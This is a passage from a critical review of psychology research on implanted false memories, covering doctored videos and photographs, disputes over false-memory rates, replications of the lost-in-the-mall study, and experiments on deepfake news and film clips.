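According to this account, hearing about a video weakens people's trust in their memory, while watching it also gives them something to base a conclusion on. The two cheating experiments fit this quite well. When students were accused of a single, easily forgotten mistake, almost as many fully believed the accusation after hearing about a video as after seeing it. When they were accused of three mistakes, not remembering them should have been stronger evidence that they hadn't happened. The number of students who fully believed the accusation fell from nine to two among those who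 had only heard about the video, but did not fall among those who had watched it.

But Nash and Wade did not design the experiments to make that comparison. They ran the two experiments separately, and the second used more and easier questions. They also did not ask the students whether they would have expected to remember the act. Nash and Wade note that the video may have worked in other ways, by making the accusation more plausible, making the experimenter more believable, or helping the students think of a reason for what they had done. Students who saw the video did write down more reasons, such as "I must have been expecting to get the question right".

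### Signing as a witness against someone else

People can blame their own mistakes on inattention, but a witness has to claim to have seen something. In 2010, Wade, Nash and their colleague Green tested whether a fake video would lead people to make such a claim about another person. According to the University of Warwick's press release, *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts*, 60 people did the gambling task beside a secret member of the research team. Each pair shared a bank, and participants believed that whoever made the most profit would win a prize. Afterwards, the researchers edited the film so that the team member seemed to keep money that should have gone back to the bank.

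A third of the participants formed the comparison group that the earlier experiments had lacked, and heard only that the researchers suspected the other person of cheating. Another third heard that a camera had caught the cheating, and the rest watched the fake film. The researchers then asked everyone to sign a statement, but only if they had seen the cheating.

| What participants received | Signed the statement |
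|---|---|
| An accusation | About 5% |
| An accusation and word of a video | 10% |
| An accusation and the fake video | Nearly 40% at the first request, and another 10% at the second |

With about 20 people in each group, these figures amount to roughly one person, two people and ten. They also conflict with a later account by some of the same researchers. *Encouraging eyewitnesses to falsely corroborate allegations* (Wright, Nash and Wade, 2015) gives an overall signing rate of 28% for the 2010 study, whereas the rates in the press release average about 22%. It also reports that people who saw the video were three times as likely to sign as those who only heard about it, while the press release implies about five times. The video group signed much more often in both accounts, but exactly how much more is uncertain.

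According to the press release, almost half of those who saw the video "were prepared to believe" it over what they had seen themselves. The signatures don't prove this, because participants had their own screens to watch and may not have known what the other player was doing. Someone persuaded by the video that the other player had cheated might sign to help the researchers, while knowing that they had not seen it happen.

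Wright and colleagues' own experiment shows how much signing depends on social pressure. They repeated the procedure with 72 people. The experimenter chatted with half of them for about five minutes before the task, asking about their journey and where they came from. She turned away from the rest and gave them one-word answers. Later, she told everyone that the person beside them had cheated, and showed half of each group a fake video of it. She said a signature would lead to disciplinary action against that person and help her reclaim the money she had spent on participants that day.

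The counts below follow from the totals and test statistics that Wright and colleagues published. Each group had 18 people.

| Experimenter | Evidence | Signed at first request | Signed after both requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Told of video | 1 | 4 |
| Friendly | Told of video | 8 | 10 |
| Cold | Saw video | 8 | 10 |
| Friendly | Saw video | 9 | 14 |

A few minutes of small talk had as much effect as the fake video, though it gave participants no information about whether anyone had cheated. After one request, the two together had little more effect than either alone, so Wright and colleagues suggest that both worked by making the accusation more credible. They are cautious about this because the pattern disappeared after the second request. A simpler possibility is that people like to help someone who has been pleasant to them. The cold treatment may also have put people off. The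 study had no neutral experimenter for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from friendliness and how much from coldness.

Seven of the 38 people who signed (18%) went further and made up details of the cheating in secretly recorded conversations with a second team member. One claimed to have noticed the other player "scooping up a lot of money". The seven came from all four groups, including those that saw no video, so compliance probably explains much of the signing in both this experiment and the 2010 one. It is a weaker explanation for Nash and Wade's cheating experiments, where students admitted guilt to a stranger who had not asked them to sign anything.

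### Proof, familiarity or material for imagination

The picture studies had not settled whether a fake image works as proof or as material for imagination. Nash, Wade and Brewer tried to find out in *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?* (2009). They considered three explanations for what they call the doctored-evidence effect, the tendency of faked photographs and videos to produce false beliefs and false memories.

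- **Familiarity.** An image makes the event come to mind easily, and people mistake this fluency for remembering. In a 2002 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, people were more confident that they had broken a window as children when they had to unscramble "dwniwo" to read the question. They seem to have mistaken the small success of solving the anagram for recognition.
- **Imagery.** An image supplies details that match people's real memories, such as a room or a face, and so makes an imagined scene more convincing, as the class photographs may have done.
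- **Credibility.** People treat the image as strong evidence that the event happened, so they accept a vaguer or less familiar mental picture as a memory of it.

Sixty students and staff at Warwick took part. Each sat at a table opposite a research assistant and copied 26 simple actions while a camera filmed them both. The assistant performed each action for 15 seconds, then the participant copied it for 15 seconds. Clapping, saluting, clicking the fingers and flexing an arm were not part of the session. For each participant, the researchers put two of these four actions in a video and kept the other two for comparison.

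After the participant left, the assistant filmed herself performing the two chosen actions. Participants returned two days later and watched 12 clips: 10 of actions from the real session and two of the false ones. The researchers had randomly assigned each person to one of three versions.

1. The first showed the participant watching the assistant. For the false actions, the researchers used a split screen to join the new film of the assistant to spare film of the participant looking on.
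2. The second was the same video with the participant's half of the screen covered, so that only the assistant was visible.
3. The third showed a male stranger performing the same actions in a different room.

At most, the videos showed participants watching a false action, never performing one. Since participants had copied every action they watched, they could infer that they had copied this one too. The experimenter did not say where the clips came from.

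Participants watched the clips twice. The first time, they estimated how often they performed each action in an average week, and the second time, they wrote down its name. After five minutes of anagrams, they took a surprise test on 28 actions. They rated from 1 to 8 how strongly they believed they had performed each one in the first session and how clearly they remembered doing it.

Each explanation predicted a different pattern. If familiarity was responsible, all three videos should work, because all showed the false actions. If imagery was responsible, the two videos with the right room and the right person should work better than the one with the stranger. If credibility was responsible, the video that showed the participant should work best, because only that video was evidence about what the participant had done.

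All three videos raised both belief and memory ratings for the false actions, compared with the two actions that had not appeared on video. Even watching a stranger clap in another room made people less sure that they had not clapped themselves. The video that included the participant raised ratings more than the other two did, by over 1.2 standard deviations in every comparison. It also produced more ratings of 7 or 8, which the researchers counted as definite false beliefs and false memories. The video of the assistant alone raised ratings no more than the video of the stranger.

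Nash and colleagues concluded that familiarity contributes to the effect but that credibility is its main cause. The experiment provided little evidence that imagery contributes, at least for this kind of event. They add that imagery could matter more when the supposed event is further in the past or when more time passes before the test. Participants in this experiment took the test minutes after the video and two days after the session. The photograph studies, which used supposed childhood balloon rides, differ on both counts, so the result may not apply to them.

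Participants do not seem to have been playing along. Of those who saw themselves in the video, only two guessed that the study involved fake evidence. At the end, 60% of all participants could pick out the two actions they had not performed, but many did so by elimination, as some people did in the shopping-mall study. People who had seen themselves on video identified slightly fewer of the false actions than the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

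The evidence that credibility mattered is still indirect, because the researchers did not ask participants how convincing they found the videos. They inferred it from the strong effect of the version that showed the participant. But that version also showed more of the original scene, so it may have felt more familiar too. Consistent with this, average belief in actions that people really had performed rose from 7.35 when the video showed the stranger to 7.77 when it showed the assistant and 7.93 when it showed both the assistant and the participant.

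Nash and colleagues reply that adding the assistant and the right room raised belief in the true actions but not in the false ones, so extra familiarity is unlikely to explain the much larger effect of adding the participant. This is reasonable, but the rise in belief could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and ratings so close to the maximum of 8 could not rise much further.

Seeing themselves on video might also have helped participants imagine performing the actions. The researchers argue that this would have raised the ratings for every action, including the two that had not appeared on video. They subtracted the ratings for those two before comparing the groups, so any general boost should cancel out. But the subtraction would not remove a boost limited to the actions on screen. Someone who sees themselves watching a salute may find it easier to picture themselves saluting, but not clapping.

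The evidence that images create familiarity is also incomplete. All participants estimated how often they performed each action and wrote its name, so they had to think about themselves doing it, and they later saw the same action named in the test. That could have made the false actions familiar even without the images. The experiment had no group that did both tasks from a written list, so it could not show how much the video added. It did show that putting people in the picture makes a large difference, and credibility is the most likely reason.

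A virtual-reality experiment published in 2009 is a partial test of whether images affect memory only when they are credible, since nobody could take its images for recordings. The researchers randomly assigned 55 preschool and elementary-school children to sit idle, imagine an unusual event, watch a virtual child take part in it, or watch a virtual double of themselves do so. They questioned the children before this, immediately afterwards and about five days later.

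Elementary-school children who had seen their own double or had only imagined the event developed more false memories than those who had sat idle. Preschoolers were about equally likely to develop them in all four conditions. A simulation could therefore produce false memories in the older children even though it was not a record of anything they had done. They may not have understood that it was not a record, since a child may treat a moving figure with their own face as a kind of evidence.

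*Creating non believed memories for recent autobiographical events*, a 2012 paper, describes an experiment with the copied actions in which participants saw doctored recordings that suggested they had performed extra actions. Many developed strong false memories. In a third session, the researchers told them that the videos were fake and which actions they had not performed, then tested their beliefs and memories again. They then believed less strongly that they had performed those actions, but something like a memory of performing them remained.

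## Recounts, critics and repeat studies, 2016–2025

By 2016 researchers had published about 20 implantation studies with adults, and the reported rates of false memory ranged from 0% to more than 70%. The rates varied partly because the events and interviews differed, and partly because nearly every team scored false memories by its own definition. Two groups then looked for an overall rate. Alan Scoboria and colleagues rescored the original transcripts, while Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews sorted the published figures by how strict each definition had been. The two groups disagreed about how easily people form false memories, and the argument has continued since.

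### Scoring 423 reports the same way

*A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016) collected 423 participants' accounts of the false event from their final interviews. The eight studies included the 2002 balloon experiment, the 2004 class-photograph experiment and the 2005 comparison of a photograph with a description. Several of the researchers had run the original studies. Transcripts from four other studies, including the original mall study, no longer existed.

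Each pair of scorers rated only one feature of the reports, so that a general impression of a report could not influence all its ratings. A report's category depended on how far the participant accepted the suggested event, how much they added to it, and how many sensory images they described. Saying "I remember" was not enough for a report to be classed as a memory. Anyone who said at the end that they did not remember the event went into a separate category, however vivid their account.

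| Category | What the report contained | Share of 423 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust false memory | Complete acceptance, with moderate added detail and imagery | 11% |
| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, with moderate added detail and imagery | 11% |
| Partial false memory | Moderate acceptance, with at least some added detail and imagery | 9% |
| Accepted only | Some acceptance, but too little else to count as a memory | 23% |
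| Rejected | A vivid account from someone who said they did not remember the event | 10% |
| No memory | No sign of acceptance | 36% |

Some kind of false memory was found in 30% of participants, and another 23% accepted the event to some degree. In all, 22% of participants had full or robust memories, which together roughly match the clear memories of earlier studies. Of these participants, 91% said explicitly that they remembered the event, compared with 36% of those with partial memories. Participants' own ratings of how much they remembered and relived the event also fitted the scorers' categories.

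In two of the studies, 116 participants rated how strongly they believed the event had happened, on a scale of 1 to 8. The average was 4.71, and 28% chose the highest rating. Scorers had put people in the "no memory" category because they saw no sign that those people accepted the event, yet belief ratings did not differ reliably between categories. Transcripts may be a poor guide to what people believe, so the 23% is only a rough estimate.

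Scoboria and colleagues also compared the share of people with any false memory under different methods.

| Method | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details, such as a teacher's name | 40% | 24% |
| Guided imagery | 37% | 19% |
| A photograph that seemed to show the event | 26% | 34% |

The rate was highest, at 46%, when the suggestion included personal details and guided imagery but no photograph of the event. People who saw a faked photograph accepted the event about as readily as other participants, but described fewer mental images of it. This is consistent with Garry and Wade's 2005 proposal that a photograph limits what people imagine.

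However, the comparison is weak evidence that faked photographs produce fewer false memories than other methods. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to these methods across the eight studies, and every faked photograph showed a balloon ride. Many of the other participants heard about trouble at school or a spilled punch bowl, which may be easier to confuse with a real event. The group without a faked photograph also included the 23 students who had received a genuine class photograph in 2004. If 65% of them had false memories, as the original scorers judged, leaving them out would lower that group's rate from 34% to about 30% and remove roughly half the gap.

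### The case for a lower rate

Brewin and Andrews were concerned about how expert witnesses described this research in court, particularly in cases about childhood abuse. They argued that a full memory, true or false, requires both a recollective experience, such as a visual image of the event, and confidence that it accurately records what happened. Without evidence of this confidence, they classed the memory as only partial.

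They then calculated three averages from the published studies. On average, 47% of participants had some recollective experience, however vague or speculative. The average was 25% in studies that excluded images that participants did not take for memories, and 15% in studies that also required some evidence of confidence. They concluded that the true rate was at most about 15%.

The drop from 47% to 15% partly reflects differences between studies. Brewin and Andrews included a study in each of their three averages only if its scoring system allowed it, so the averages come from different sets of experiments. A few very high rates also raised the 47% average, since the median was 34%.

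The highest rate came from a 2015 experiment by Shaw and Porter. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, a review for expert witnesses, reports that 60 students took part in three interviews about one true and one invented event from early adolescence. For half the students, the invented event was a crime that had brought them into contact with the police. Interviewers used social pressure, long pauses and guided imagery, and 70% of these students reported what Shaw and Porter called rich false memories. Brewin and Andrews point out that the students had little confidence in these memories. Most of the published examples were minor scuffles, and in a British survey almost half of 11- to 17-year-olds admitted to at least one criminal act, so some students may have been describing something they had done.

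The same doubt applies to milder events. Hyman and Billings gave an example of a clear false memory in which a student described bumping a table so that glasses tipped over onto people, but did not think there had been a pitcher. Brewin and Andrews suggest that the student may have been remembering a different, real spill. Parents do not know or remember everything that happens to their children.

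Their other main argument is that scorers count more memories than participants report. In a 2013 balloon study by Otgaar and colleagues, scorers credited 36% of participants with a memory of the ride, but only 20% of participants said they had one. Even the students with clear memories in Hyman and Billings's study rated their confidence at an average of 2.6 on a scale of 1 to 5.

### One report under both schemes

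An interview in *Lost in the Mall Again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023), a later repeat of the mall study, shows how the two approaches differ. The participant, who had remembered nothing in the previous interview, now felt they remembered running down some stairs into a shop called Penney's, finding that their mother wasn't there, and staying with an old woman who had grey hair and a navy skirt. They did not remember being reunited with their mother, but said that they obviously had been.

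The table applies the published definitions to this account. It is an illustration, since neither team scored the interview this way.

| Question | Evidence in the account | Scoboria and colleagues | Brewin and Andrews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person accept the event? | Assumes that the reunion happened | Moderate or complete acceptance | Belief is present |
| Does the person add details? | The stairs, the grey hair, the navy skirt | Moderate added detail | Not enough without confidence |
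| Are there images? | "Snapshots of it in my head" | Moderate imagery | Recollective experience is present |
| Does the person trust the images? | Keeps saying "I feel like" and finds the new details "weird" | Not a separate requirement | Confidence is not shown |
| **Category** | | **Full or robust false memory** | **Partial false memory** |

The account would count toward the 30% and the 22%, but not the 15%. More detail about the skirt would not change this, but the account would also count toward the 15% if the participant said they were sure the images came from a real event.

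Much of the apparent gap between 30% and 15% comes from partial memories, which only the 30% figure includes. Andrews and Brewin (2016) noted in *False Memories and Free Speech*, their reply to critics, that their 15% was about midway between two of Scoboria's stricter counts. The published versions of those counts are 11% for robust memories alone and 22% for full and robust memories together. The two groups' estimates for firmly held memories are therefore not very far apart.

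### Disputes over what the rate means

The journal that published Brewin and Andrews's review also published a set of commentaries. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, objected most strongly to calling 15% an upper bound, because that average included control conditions and conditions meant to produce few false memories. They also argued that a few meetings with a graduate student put much less pressure on people than months with a therapist, and that memories tend to become richer with each interview. They wrote that even a 15% rate would be serious, since only 6.8% of American adults ever have post-traumatic stress disorder.

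They are right about the ceiling, but their expectation that longer and stronger suggestion would produce higher rates, though plausible, goes beyond the experiments. Andrews and Brewin replied that the laboratory procedure is not weak, because it combines pressure to remember with apparent proof from a trusted relative or a doctored photograph. A therapist can suggest that something happened, but was not there and cannot confirm it. Andrews and Brewin declined to say whether false memories are more common in the laboratory or in therapy, which fairly reflects the evidence.

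Scoboria and Mazzoni (2017), in *Invited commentary on Brewin and Andrews (2016)*, questioned the focus on full memories. They cited a 2015 analysis by Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold, who pooled eight experiments in which researchers gave people false information about childhood experiences with food. False belief accounted for the resulting changes in people's attitudes and in what they intended to eat, and remembering the experience made no further difference. A person who believes a parent abused them might cut off contact without remembering any abuse. Andrews and Brewin agreed that such a belief could do great damage, but noted that the measured effects on behaviour were mostly small changes in what people ate.

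If behaviour depends on belief rather than memory, the share of people who accept a false event matters more than the share who remember it. In the pooled transcripts, 53% accepted the false event, including those who remembered it.

Scoboria and Mazzoni also argued that scoring errors run in both directions, because scorers sometimes miss a memory that a participant has. Andrews and Brewin checked this against the 2013 balloon study. Participants disagreed 41% of the time when scorers judged that they had a memory, but only 9% of the time when scorers judged that they had none, so at least in that study, errors mostly inflated the false-memory rate.

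Other commentators were similarly divided. In *Additional Questions about the Applicability of “False Memory” Research*, Becker-Blease and Freyd (2016) supported the review and added that journals may be more likely to publish studies that succeed in planting memories. In *Dangerously neglecting courtroom realities*, Smeets, Merckelbach and colleagues (2017) argued that even 15% would be enough to cause miscarriages of justice if courts ignored it.

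The exchange was unusually hostile. Nash and colleagues suspected that the journal had accepted the review without sending it to referees, because acceptance took 28 days, compared with an average of 282 for its other recent research articles. Andrews and Brewin accused their critics of trying to suppress debate and quoted an earlier referee who had called the manuscript "a biased rant". These accusations do not affect the figures, which both sides continued to argue over when a much larger version of the mall study appeared.

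### The mall study repeated with 123 people

Murphy and colleagues followed the 1995 mall procedure closely but published their methods and planned analyses in advance. They recruited 123 people in Ireland, each with an older relative who was fairly confident that the participant had never been lost in a shopping centre. They excluded another 63 people whose relatives thought it might have happened. Participants filled in an online survey instead of a paper booklet and did both interviews by video.

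| Stage | Partial | Full | Any false memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 16 | 2 | 15% |
| First interview | 19 | 5 | 19% |
| Second interview | 33 | 10 | 35% |

The final rate was higher than the original 25%, but the original sample was so small that the two results are compatible. The researchers had decided beforehand that any rate from 15% to 35% would count as a successful repeat. Only 8% of participants had full memories.

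Unlike in 1995, the rate rose with each interview. The interviewers encouraged people to imagine and speculate, which may explain the increase. Reports of true events also rose, from 75% to 87%, so the interviews seem to have made people more willing to report memories, accurate or not.

Before revealing the deception, the interviewers asked participants directly whether they remembered each event. Only 14% said they remembered being lost, while another 52% said they believed it had happened but did not remember it. Two thirds therefore accepted an invented event, most of them without remembering it. The rate for true events also fell with the direct question, from 87% to 75%, so scorers seem to have overcounted real memories as well as false ones.

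Scorers also agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and a third person settled their differences. Agreement between the scorers' categories and participants' own answers was lower, at 0.46.

People with false memories of the mall rated them as less clear than their true memories (3.2 compared with 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10) and were less willing to testify about them. When the interviewers said that one event was invented, 85% of all participants correctly chose the mall.

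The researchers also gave interview extracts to 1,006 Irish adults acting as jurors, without warning them that any of the events might be false. When a participant had claimed to remember being lost, 70% of the jurors who read the account believed it had happened, compared with 58% when the participant neither remembered nor believed it. Murphy and colleagues concluded that false memories can convince observers, but a claimed memory added only about 12 percentage points. Most of the jurors' belief therefore seems to have come from a general readiness to trust what they read.

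### Were they remembering being lost?

Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?*, re-examined the transcripts of the 43 people whom the Irish scorers had judged to have false memories. On average, participants explicitly recalled fewer than two of the suggested story's six core details. Being lost was missing from 20% of the full memories and 58% of the partial ones.

These percentages correspond to two of the 10 people with full memories and 19 of the 33 with partial memories. The other 22 people, 18% of the whole sample, did recall being lost, but some may have been recalling a real occasion. According to *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, a statement from Andrews's university, Royal Holloway, half of those judged to have false memories had been lost before, at another time or place, and none of the 43 reported an entirely false memory.

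Murphy and colleagues had already checked for real memories in a narrower way. They found three people who reported the memory in the first survey, said at the end of the study that they remembered it, and still said so after learning the story was invented. Removing these three would lower the false-memory rate only from 35% to 33%. This check would miss someone who gradually attached a real memory, such as being lost on a beach, to the suggested story about a shopping centre.

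Such a person is hard to classify, because the fear and the search for a parent would be real, but the shopping centre and the elderly rescuer would not. *Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply co-written by Paul Riesthuis, treats such mixtures as a normal result of how people rebuild memories. It rejects the conclusion it attributes to Andrews and Brewin, that the true rate is only 4%, or about five of the 123 people, and argues that even a low rate can matter in practice.

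The reply is right that a false memory does not have to be wholly invented, but that does not justify counting people who never recalled being lost as having a false memory of being lost. Excluding them while keeping the mixed memories gives the 18% above, close to the 14% who themselves said they remembered the event. Counting only wholly invented episodes gives a much lower figure.

The summary of the reply also describes the original 35% as people who developed "false beliefs or memories". Murphy and colleagues had scored all of them as having false memories, and had used participants' own answers to count separately those who believed the story but didn't remember it. Murphy and Greene (2025) published their own reply, *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, about the difficulty of counting and classifying such reports.

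The Irish study had no comparison group that answered questions about being lost without being given a relative's supposed account. Such a group would show how often repeated interviews alone bring up real or half-real memories. Until a study includes one, researchers can use the transcripts to narrow down how many people remembered the event, but not to determine how many of those memories the false story caused.

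### The balloon study repeated in Scandinavia

A repeat of the 2002 photograph experiment should suffer less from confusion with real events than a study about getting lost, because getting lost is common and few people have ridden in a hot-air balloon. *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, by Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues, reports such a repeat "with a Scandinavian twist". Nearly half of the participants who saw a doctored picture of their younger selves claimed to remember the fake event.

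This is close to the original result and shows that the effect did not depend on one laboratory in New Zealand. But most of the original memories were only partial, so the similarity is not evidence that a fake photograph convinces half of the people who see it.

### Reducing false memories after planting them

If people form false memories by mistaking where an image came from, asking them to reconsider its source might undo the mistake. Oeberst and colleagues tested this in a 2021 experiment described in *Unringing the bell*, a paper on how to debrief people after false-memory studies. Parents helped the researchers invent plausible childhood events, and their adult children discussed the events in three interviews.

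For some events, the interviewers used minimal suggestion. They were friendly and said that the parents had supplied the events, but did little else. For others, they used what the researchers called massive suggestion, which meant guided imagery, praise for any detail the participant came up with, and encouragement to try harder. Scorers then classified the reports using Scoboria and colleagues' scheme.

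At the end of the third interview, the researchers tried to reverse the memories in two steps.

1. **Source sensitization.** They reminded participants that a memory may come from a photograph or a relative's story instead of from the person's own experience.
2. **False memory sensitization.** They explained that people rebuild memories when they recall them, and that this can produce memories of things that never happened.

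The procedure reduced the false memories. Both steps encourage the slower kind of source monitoring, and the result fits the finding that warnings reduce the misinformation effect.

Another possible explanation is that participants who hear a talk about false memories may guess that one of the events was invented and withdraw their claim to remember it, while their experience of remembering stays much the same. This is the reverse of the compliance problem that affects the planting of memories. A warning is also useful only if people can give up false memories without losing faith in their true ones.

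### Remembering without believing

Some people go on experiencing a memory after they have stopped believing it. Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory, the reverse of a false belief. For example, someone might clearly picture falling into a pond as a child, then learn from a parent that their brother fell in instead. They accept the correction but still remember the cold water and the weeds as they did before.

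Nonbelieved memories are possible because belief and recollection depend on different things. Brewin and Andrews cite a 2014 study by Scoboria and colleagues in which sensory detail, emotion and the feeling of reliving an event predicted whether people recollected the event, but not whether they believed it had occurred. Plausibility strongly predicted belief but only weakly predicted recollection. A parent's correction makes the fall into the pond implausible, so belief drops, but the correction doesn't change the mental picture of the water.

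The fake-video experiment of 2012 produced such memories in the laboratory, but it is less clear how often they occur for childhood events. The 10% of participants in the pooled transcripts who gave vivid accounts but denied remembering do not seem to be examples, because they rated their remembering and reliving as low as people with no memory at all did. They seem to have pictured the event and recognized that they were imagining it, which is successful source monitoring.

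If belief drives most behaviour, as the food experiments suggest, persuading people that an event did not happen may prevent most of the harm even when the image stays. But they have to remember the correction. Someone who later forgets the parent's explanation will still have the image of the pond, with nothing to mark it as false.

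## From altered news photographs to AI-edited snapshots, 2007–2025

From 2007, researchers also altered pictures of things outside people's private lives, such as protests, political meetings, films and strangers' weddings. These experiments suggested nothing about the participant's own past, so they are not implantation studies. At most, participants accepted or misremembered something about a public event or a picture they had seen a few minutes earlier, so the results are examples of the misinformation effect. But the samples are much larger than in the balloon and gambling studies, and researchers first tested pictures and videos made with AI in experiments of this kind.

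### Protests and invented politics

Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, showed 299 people aged 19 to 84 either original or doctored photographs of two protests, one in Beijing's Tiananmen Square in 1989 and one in Rome in 2003. As Thompson describes in *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*, they added a watching crowd to the picture of a lone man in front of a row of tanks. They added riot police and a masked demonstrator to the picture of the Rome protest, which had been peaceful.

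People who saw the doctored Beijing picture gave higher estimates of how many had taken part. Those who saw the doctored Rome picture rated the protest as more violent and more negative, recalled more damage and injuries, and said they would be less likely to join a protest in future. UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007) combines these results, as if participants had remembered both events as bigger and more violent. Most participants had presumably followed the protests only in the news, if at all, so they could have inferred from the picture what the protests were like without remembering anything.

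A much larger study drew on a survey in the online magazine Slate. In May 2010 the magazine invited readers to say how they felt about political events of the past decade, and 5,269 took part. Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013) analysed the answers in *False memories of fabricated political events*. Each reader saw three real events and one of five invented ones, each with a photograph and a short caption. For each event, readers could say that they remembered seeing it, remembered it happening but had not seen it, did not remember it, or remembered it differently.

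Half the readers said they remembered the invented event, and 27% said they remembered seeing it. The lower figure is closer to measuring false memories, because people can "remember" that a politician did something without having seen it, just as they remember who won an election. Some readers described their reactions at the time. One wrote of a Hillary Clinton advertisement that never ran that "it solidified my disgust with Mrs. Clinton as a candidate".

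The rates ranged from 31% for President Bush entertaining a baseball star at his ranch during Hurricane Katrina to 68% for the Clinton advertisement. Doctoring does not explain this range, since the second-highest rate, 65%, was for an angry exchange between Dick Cheney and John Edwards in a television debate, which was illustrated with a genuine photograph. Only the caption was false, and only in part, because the two men had discussed Cheney's daughter in the debate, but politely. No group read the captions without photographs, so the study measured their combined effect.

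Political views mattered for two of the five events. The odds of remembering Bush's holiday were about three times as high for liberals as for conservatives, while conservatives had about twice the odds of remembering seeing Barack Obama shake hands with the president of Iran. Frenda and colleagues suggest that people more easily form a false memory of an event when it fits what they already think of the person in it, and a follow-up experiment supported this. In a study of 3,140 people during an Irish referendum campaign on abortion, voters on each side were also more likely to remember an invented scandal about the other side, according to Neuroscience News' *Fake news can lead to false memories*.

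The Slate readers then learned that one of their four events was false and tried to pick it out. Overall, 63% succeeded, but only 53% of those who had said they remembered the false event did. About a quarter of all readers had therefore remembered it and still could not identify it as false. Participants in the shopping-mall studies did better, with about four in five identifying the false story. A caption about a politician is easier to confuse with half-forgotten news than a story about oneself is.

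### Fakes that people knew were fake

Robert Nash, who had run the gambling experiments with Wade, wanted to know whether doctored news pictures affect only people who think they are real. *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, his 2018 paper, reported three experiments with British adults.

The first experiment used a photograph of a runner carrying the Olympic torch through cheering crowds in 2012. A graphic artist added riot police and anti-Olympic placards, and gave the runner a worried face. Participants saw the genuine picture, the doctored one, or the doctored one with a prominent note saying it had been Photoshopped. The other two used a picture of the 2011 royal wedding, to which the artist added protesters and police, either convincingly or very badly. In the bad version, some figures were the wrong size or colour, and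 a police motorcycle had no front wheel.

Nash took the picture away and asked people to answer from memory. The main question was how many of every 1,000 spectators had come to protest. The table gives the median answers.

| Experiment | Genuine photograph | Convincing fake | Obvious fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay, 203 people | 5 | 35 | 10 (with a note) |
| Royal wedding, 174 people | 3 | 11 | 10 (badly made) |
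| Royal wedding, 217 people | 10 | 20 | 10 (badly made) |

In the last experiment, the typical answer was the same after the obvious fake as after the genuine photograph. But more people gave very high answers after the fake, which raised the average from 29 to 60.

Combining the experiments, Nash estimated that convincing fakes raised the answers by 0.70 standard deviations and obvious ones by 0.50. He concluded that exposing a fake does not reliably weaken its effect. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from zero to 0.40, so a warning might do nothing or remove more than half of the effect. Some people may also have missed the note about Photoshop. When Nash tested it on 32 volunteers, five could not repeat even roughly what it said.

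Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought Nash wanted. In the third experiment he added decoy questions about policing, and only five people came close to guessing what the study was about.

The effect of the obvious fakes seems to conflict with the experiment on copied actions, in which Nash and his colleagues concluded that doctored video works mainly because people find it credible. Nash suggests that the obvious fakes made the idea of unrest familiar, or reminded people of pictures of other protests. Journalists had speculated before both events that there would be protests. The questions in the experiments were also very different. People have some memory of whether they saluted in a laboratory two days ago, but few have any idea how many protesters attended a royal wedding, so even a picture they distrust may raise their guess.

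The effects in Nash's experiments were also narrow, mostly limited to beliefs about what the artist had added to the picture. Both kinds of fake raised estimates of how many people the police had arrested, and convincing fakes slightly raised ratings of violence. Neither kind reliably changed what people thought of the events or whether they would attend or protest at one in future. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus had found more effects, with reliable differences in 16 of 27 tests by Nash's count.

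### Deepfake video and plain text

A deepfake is a video, picture or recording in which AI makes someone appear to say or do something they did not, often by putting one person's face on another's body. When deepfakes spread after 2017, some writers expected them to distort memory more than any earlier kind of misinformation. In the Warwick experiments, seeing a fake video had sometimes convinced students of their own guilt more fully than hearing about one, which gave this expectation some support.

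Murphy and Flynn, in *Deepfake false memories* (2022), ran the first direct tests of whether deepfakes cause false memories. In two experiments, they gave 682 people invented news stories as text, as text with a photograph, or as text with a deepfake video. Some people reported false memories after watching the deepfakes, but the videos did not consistently produce more of them than the other formats. The effect may have depended on the story, although the source for this is weak, a set of student notes titled *Experiment 1 in "Deepfake False Memories" Results* (1Cademy, 2021). According to the notes, people were more likely to remember a story about a remake of *The Shining* when it came with a photograph or a deepfake, but this was not true of a story about Obama.

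Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Face/Off*, followed this up with invented film remakes, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. They used deepfake clips of these remakes that film fans had posted on YouTube and Reddit. Each of the 436 participants read short descriptions of four real remakes and two invented ones, and three of the six descriptions came with a clip. Participants then said whether they had seen the remake, seen parts of it, heard of it, or never heard of it.

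| Invented remake | "Remembered" after text and deepfake | "Remembered" after text alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% |
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% |

None of the four differences was large enough to rule out chance. The average rate of 49% includes everyone Murphy and colleagues counted as having at least heard of the nonexistent remake, not just those who remembered watching it. All the participants had just read a description of the remake, so a person who answered "I've heard of it" might have been mistaken about when they heard of it, or might have been referring to that description.

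This loose scoring makes the 49% hard to interpret, but it affected both formats alike, so the comparison between them is sounder. The clips also did not make the invented films seem more real. After being told that some of the films might be fake, participants rated the invented ones about 30 out of 100 for truthfulness, with or without a clip. For real remakes, a clip raised the rating from 62 to 71.

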